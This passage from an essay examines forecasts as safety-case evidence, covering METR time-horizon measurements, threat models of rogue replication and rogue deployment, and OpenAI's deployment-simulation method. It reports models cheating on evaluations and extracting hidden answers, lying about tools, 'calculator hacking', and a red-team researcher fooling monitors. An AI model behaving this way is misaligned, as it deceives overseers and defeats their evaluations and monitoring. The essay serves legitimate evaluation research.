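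Scoring also depends on the wording of the question. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A reader who wants to know whether governments will intervene would already call the forecast nearly right, but it will be scored as if none had intervened unless a government restricts a system before its release.

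Critics found a more serious problem in the panel's first report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected to a question that limited people to three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. Others noticed that the report had misdescribed a question that partly asked people to predict how others would judge the outcome. The institute revised the report in response, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. If a safety case cited a forecast of what a panel will say about AI as a forecast of AI itself, no scoring rule could detect the error.

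### Are extinction estimates too unreliable for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these catastrophe figures. They start from the political principle that a state that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of open models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability therefore has to come with reasons, and they consider where those reasons could come from.

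One is past cases. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, but nothing resembles extinction from AI closely enough. Another is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small ones and calculating the energy of an impact, but no comparable model exists of technical progress and how governments respond to it. Without either, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a probability is a guess. They note that the high end of the tournament's AI experts and the low end of its superforecasters differ by a factor of at least 100. (The medians differ by a factor of eight.)

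A good track record could justify trusting someone's guess, but they argue that no such record is possible here. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

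Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability under 1%, and on half of those G is too high by less than a factor of two. Most of the noise comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough on either score. If all the questions were about rare events, the few hundred needed to tell Ines from Tom would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to say that no scoring rule can adequately penalise such errors. But their practical conclusion still holds, because there aren't a few hundred resolved questions about AI disasters.

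They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimating the probability of a rare event far more than overestimating it, so a forecaster with a wide range of uncertainty scores best by giving an estimate near the top of that range.

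The selection effect is plausible, but the scoring argument is weaker. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. In relative terms this is near the top of the range, since it is fifty times the lower figure and half the higher one. But the cost-loss rule also requires the average, so it is the number a decision maker needs when weighing a precaution against its cost.

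Some evidence since 2024 supports them. The institute's own check found no link between accuracy and views on extinction, as they would have predicted. Other evidence does not support their advice that anyone who did use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. They reasoned that trained forecasters do better than subject experts, but in the tournament the groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were clearly more accurate on AI progress.

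In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus writing in a personal capacity, replied that probabilities are useful even for unique events and can be useful to policymakers. One of her reasons is accountability, since probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well. This works for milestones but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to keep the records. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill, and object mainly that the milestones are often too narrow. For example, they agreed with the 96% chance that Metaculus gave at the time for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but pointed out that the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

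A reader commenting on the essay makes a stronger objection, that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast with no past cases or theory to support it. They promised to argue for it in a later essay, but by their own standard an argument from judgement would not be enough. Their preferred policies are easier to defend because they should help whatever the risk turns out to be. The commenter reasonably asks that these policies also work if the risk is high.

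Another reader points out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a probability of extinction alone doesn't show this. That probability already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the disaster. The biorisk study is more useful here than the tournament's extinction figures because it compares outcomes with and without safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and they leave open whether forecasts can help companies make their own decisions. In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof. If past cases, theory and track records can't justify a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe, they can't justify an estimate of one in ten million either, so a developer that needs the lower estimate to release a model has no argument for releasing it.

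## Forecasts of capability used as safety evidence

Short-term forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked within months, while forecasts of extinction may never be scorable. In November 2025, METR argued that OpenAI's models would remain too weak to cause two kinds of catastrophe over the next six months. It published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to see which parts proved correct.

### How METR measures a time horizon

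The forecast was about the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant in the real world.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

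P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI model that METR tested in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A curve through those two points gives these chances of success:

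| Time a human expert needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it can sometimes complete tasks far beyond its time horizon. The horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

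The professionals METR times come to each task without background knowledge, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. The tasks are also neater than most work, because a computer must be able to score them. Both facts suggest that an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can do less than a day of an experienced employee's job.

### The argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

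METR considered two threats that it regards as steps towards an AI takeover. One is that AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off an explosion in capabilities. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires the money and computers it needs to run independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down.

METR started by checking that the model was on trend. Its horizon, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, was a little above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then looked for reasons why the figure might be too low. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. With both changes it was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

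METR then projected the horizon forward. It resampled its data many times, and each time re-estimated the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the simulated projections, so only 2.5% of them were higher. The figure for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

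This was far above the most likely outcome. If the horizon had doubled every 165 days, the average pace since 2023 on the same set of tasks, it would have been between six and seven hours by mid-April, even with the 60 days included.

METR thought most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its working limit. OpenAI gave METR confidential information that supported this choice. Agents at the limit would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game only by interacting with it, and METR expected their 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long.

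METR argued that this was not enough for either threat. In at least some areas, checking and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time a programmer would need to write it, so programmers who had to check everything could not become ten times as fast even if the AI wrote the code instantly. Rogue replication would require an AI to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to catch it. METR had also found that agents did worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Agents that solved many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine.

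METR did not say at what horizon either threat would become realistic. It said only that 20 hours was below that level, so a model could pass the 20-hour limit without being dangerous. The limit was only about 0.6 doublings, or two to three months of growth, above the worst case.

The argument depended on the trend continuing. METR could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power, and did not estimate how likely one was. Even a small chance of a break could account for most of the risk of passing the limit.

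METR also relied on several assurances from OpenAI without verifying them. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

The resampling did not account for METR's choices about scoring. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes and removed the faulty tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for the existing model was 17.4 hours, already above the worst case for April. METR had good reasons for its scoring, but the 97.5th percentile was a worst case only if those choices were right.

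### What the next models could do

The table shows what METR measured over the following months. The website Metavert, in *METR Benchmarking*, compiled these figures from METR's data file.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 hours |
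| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which would have been above the worst case for April. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. The data file lists Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours, but METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

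OpenAI's models stayed well within METR's worst-case projection. GPT-5.4's time horizon was less than half of what that projection allowed and slightly below the average trend. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the model reached only 13 hours even when its cheating was counted as success. This comparison covers only the OpenAI models that METR measured and published, while the 60-day shift was meant to cover unreleased models too.

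Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have exceeded the worst-case bound, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the bound had risen by similar amounts, it would have been between 15 and 21 hours, and nobody can say whether Mythos Preview exceeded it.

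The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A safety case that relies on a rate of growth therefore also relies on the choice of tasks, and a developer that changes its tests halfway through needs to recalculate its limit.

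A more basic problem is that METR couldn't have measured a breach of its own 20-hour limit. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In November 2025, METR had estimated that its old tasks could measure horizons up to at least about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty ones. If OpenAI had released a model with a 25-hour horizon in April, METR would have learned only that its tests could no longer measure the model's horizon.

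### Who the forecast covered

METR calculated the growth rate from OpenAI's models and drew its conclusion only about OpenAI's agents. Its forecast would have been misleading about AI in general, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in the same month, with a horizon on the old tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly 80% longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A government that wants to know whether any company is about to automate AI research needs a forecast for the leading company, whichever that turns out to be. That forecast needs a higher upper bound, because the best of several companies will usually be ahead of any one of them.

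The conclusion about safety seems to have been right for both threats. There is no sign that AI had made researchers ten times as fast by the spring of 2026. METR (2026) repeated its study of experienced programmers, who had taken 19% longer with early-2025 tools. Returning participants took 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out. Participants in a separate METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by three.

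These results also show that the argument could have held despite an error in the forecast. If OpenAI's models had reached a time horizon of 25 hours instead of 5.7, the prediction would have been wrong, but researchers would probably still have been far from a tenfold speed-up. The gap between benchmarks and real work provided a second margin, in addition to the one METR calculated. METR could not quantify this second margin, and a developer may narrow it by training its models on messier work.

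The first serious warning concerned sabotage by AI agents within AI companies, which METR had chosen not to assess in November 2025 because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover. By February and March 2026, it found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This is consistent with the forecast about rogue replication, because an agent inside a company needs less ability: it can use the company's computers and doesn't have to earn money or hide from the police. But a reader who took the November argument to cover every way of losing control of OpenAI's models would have missed one that requires less ability.

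### When the measurement failed

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a usable time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
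|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the pace METR measured in January. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice made a difference of about half a doubling. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

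It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

In November, METR measured a model and used the result to check that the trend still held, but in June it used the trend as evidence about Sol, a model it could not measure. An extrapolated trend can't show that a model has departed from it, so METR could have detected a departure only from the other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, since it would be wrong only if Sol were dramatically better than other models. But the evidence for it was weaker than in November, even though Sol was closer to being dangerous.

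### METR's risk reports

METR now relies much less on a single number. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also collected information on how the companies used agents and on incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

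The main conclusion was that agents could perhaps start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to get past monitors as the researcher did.

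This is more relevant to a safety case than a time horizon, because it concerns whether the harm could succeed. But the forecast that came with it is much vaguer. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". Its summary gave no probability or date, so nobody can score this forecast as precisely as one of a 13-hour-25-minute time horizon by April.

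METR recommends repeating the assessment regularly, so that each one needs to cover only the next few months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let it examine their agents' behaviour, the controls on those agents, and how much AI is speeding up the developers' own research. The size of that speed-up determines how long any forecast of capability stays valid.

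### A change in the trend

METR studied that speed-up at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising. Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

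On these figures, progress at Anthropic began to speed up at about the time METR was making a forecast for OpenAI that assumed the trend would hold. The change was also unlike METR's examples of a break in the trend. A developer could report a breakthrough or a giant training run to an evaluator. Help from AI that grows a little each month has no obvious starting date, and an evaluator may need a year of data to be sure that it has changed the trend.

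These conclusions are hard for outsiders to check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings but defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the most important steps.

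The study also raises doubts about the tenfold speed-up that METR used to define its first threat. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that exceeds METR's level of ten, yet progress had only doubled. The employees may be overestimating, as people often do when they judge their own gains from AI. Or they may be right about their own tasks, while experiments and computing power still limit the company's overall progress. A future safety case should therefore define the threat by the pace of progress rather than the productivity of individual researchers.

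Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

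An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above two. If a policy requires action only once there is proof that the figure has passed two, the developer could wait, perhaps for many months, while the pace kept rising. If it requires action as soon as the developer can't rule that out, Anthropic would have to act now, given METR's figures. The wording of the rule therefore matters more here than a modest improvement in the measurement would.

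### Forecasters who expected less

Experts' direct forecasts of time horizons have also been too low. AI systems came close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's year-end forecast for the 80% time horizon about seven months early. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 90 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so some of the jump may be noise.

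Cotra had already written about underestimating AI progress in her own forecasts. Few people expected the acceleration at Anthropic either. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most aggressive in the field. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

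Their revision is itself a forecast, and it relies heavily on METR's estimate, including a guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the true speed-up is 1.3, they have probably overreacted. The repeated errors in one direction still matter for a safety case. The margin formula allows for a wide spread of errors around the median forecast, but the margin is too small if the median is usually too low. A developer whose forecasters have a record like this should raise the median before adding the margin.

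### Measuring the wrong thing accurately

Even a perfect forecast of a model's score leaves open how much more capable the model will be. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. On a thermometer, each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. AI researchers have only benchmark scores, time horizons and other quantities related to capability. An increase in time horizon from one minute to two is a doubling, as is an increase from ten hours to twenty, but there is no reason to think that ability improves by the same amount in both cases.

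Lewis's argument also applies to METR's figure of 1.9. Anthropic's index combines many benchmark scores on one scale, and on a scale stretched differently, progress could have sped up by more or less. The argument applies less strongly to a prediction that a model will fail at a particular dangerous task, because that prediction doesn't depend on a scale. A safety case is stronger if it can state its threshold as failure at such a task.

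Forecasters have had the most success with a quantity even further from dangerous abilities, which is how well a model predicts text. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers measure their average error, or loss, with the logarithmic score that also serves for judging human forecasters. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token))

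A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls very regularly as developers use more computing power. Ten times as much compute reduced loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a similar law to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

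Predicting what GPT-4 could do was harder than predicting its loss. OpenAI successfully predicted how often it would solve a subset of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 did very well. Someone who extrapolated from the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, even if they had forecast its loss perfectly.

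This history is the background to a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

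Perplexity has advantages as the measure for a capability limit. A developer can predict it before an expensive training run starts, so an agreement could stop the run before it produces a model over the limit. Perplexity also changes smoothly and doesn't run out of hard questions the way METR's task set did. Companies would have to agree on the text and, because models divide text into tokens differently, on the unit, but these problems are solvable.

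Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The most serious objection for a safety case is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a time horizon of about six minutes on METR's current tasks. OpenAI's o1, released that December after extensive reinforcement learning to reason before answering, has a time horizon of 38 minutes. OpenAI has not published either model's perplexity, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain a limit on perplexity would have missed. But a limit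 on perplexity alone would give developers a strong reason to seek gains that don't lower perplexity.

On most benchmarks, companies want their models to look as capable as possible, but a company close to this limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. It could game the test by training the model on less of the kind of text the test uses, with little loss of skill at programming or hacking.

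A perplexity limit could still be used to trigger closer examination, particularly alongside limits on reinforcement learning and tests of dangerous abilities. It would be evidence that a model is safe only if combined with a prediction that no model above a certain perplexity can cause the harm in question, however the developer trains it afterwards. Scaling laws don't supply that prediction, because they describe how loss falls with compute, not what a developer can build on top of a model with a given loss.

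## Forecasts of how a model will behave after release

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of harm has to predict how the model will behave after release. This is harder than predicting a test score, because users will put the model in situations that testers didn't think of. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for making such predictions and compared its predictions with what its models later did.

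### Replaying old conversations

Most safety tests consist of prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they are difficult. They are good for finding faults but bad for estimating how common the faults will be, since a model that fails 5% of the hardest prompts will fail far fewer ordinary ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real conversations instead. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

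1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another model, the grader, label each reply according to fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how common it will be.
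5. After release, have the same grader label replies from real use, and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, if the new model lies about its tools in 200 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is that it will lie about them at the same rate after release. Fixing the grader's instructions beforehand prevents the forecast from coming true just because someone changed the definition of a lie.

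The researchers studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as help with violent crime, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

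The researchers made their "forecasts" for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but finalized those for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was correct in 7 of 13 (54%).

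The gap is less impressive than it sounds. Three of the usual test's six errors were ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. The ties occurred because every model scored 0% on the test's extremism prompts. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four of those right, and the usual test got two.

A safety case may also need a forecast of the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in the same units.

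| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

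The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 85% below GPT-5.2's real rate, but the real rate more than tripled between the two models.

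Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety case. A developer would have had to multiply every forecast by about 3.6 to avoid underestimating 19 of the 20 outcomes, and by 21 to avoid underestimating any.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to the simulation. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite its replies in real conversations and compared the rates with those from real use. Any difference had to come from how they ran the model, since the users' messages were the same. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They think the main cause was sampling replies through different software from that used to serve users, which they have since fixed. Before a release, a developer can run the same check on the model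 it already has in use.

A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the simulation. It was more accurate in nine of 20 categories and had a slightly better average score. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. These categories matter most, but nobody knows before release which they will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

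A decision maker could instead look at forecasts of large changes. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least a factor of 1.5, but in three of those eight the actual rate moved in the opposite direction. Comparing simulations of both models, as the researchers did for their 92% figure, is safer because an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, so only these could have informed the decision to release it. They scored better than the usual test on average, but an advantage that large would turn up about 13% of the time by chance. The researchers registered a revised set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The revised forecasts did better, but the researchers later corrected an error in the usual test's estimates, which narrowed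 the advantage, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Deployment Simulation can't measure behaviour that is too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day.

Methods for rarer behaviour use the fact that a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

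Every query therefore has some probability of getting a harmful reply, and a tester can estimate it even for a query that usually gets a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be among a much larger number than they have tested. They convert each query's probability p into a score:

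score = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the largest values in big samples usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the worst query's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

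−ln p, where p is the original probability, shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries, and the last two rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
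| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

The developer would probably see no harmful replies in its test, but it would have reason to expect that at least one of 100,000 users will find a query that produces a harmful reply once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query in 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

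The average error was a factor of about 50. But in most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of the model writing one exact sentence, which is often so small that even a huge relative error makes no practical difference. In a smaller experiment, they counted any reply that contained a key piece of the instructions, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Measuring the probabilities takes many samples when a harmful reply turns up once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by adjusting the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then sampling replies from that version. They weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of one. This gave estimates as good as those from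 ordinary sampling, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

They then calculate the chance that at least one query after release will be more dangerous than some chosen level:

P(at least one query with Q > τ) = 1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ

Q is a query's chance of getting a harmful reply, τ is a chosen threshold (say, 50%), and n is the number of queries. P(Q ≤ τ) is the chance that a single query's Q is at or below the threshold. If the queries are independent, P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ is the chance that this is true of all n queries.

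The table applies the formula to 10 million queries.

| Chance that one query exceeds the level | Chance that at least one of 10 million does |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.99% |

If each of the 10 million queries has a one in 100 million chance of getting a harmful reply, there is about a 10% chance that the model gives at least one.

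A forecast can be within a factor of ten of the true rate and still be too inaccurate to support a safety case. If a safety case allows a 10% chance of at least one dangerous query in 10 million, a forecast rate of 1 in 100 million meets that limit. But if the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the chance is 63%. To allow for an error of this size, the developer would need a forecast of 1 in a billion.

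Researchers have tested these methods over a much smaller range than real use would require. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require extrapolating across six. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries. A developer could reduce the gap to three orders of magnitude by testing a million queries. Angell and colleagues used about 2,300 queries to forecast the risk in about 5,400 others, which tests their estimates but involves little extrapolation.

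### Will future queries resemble past ones?

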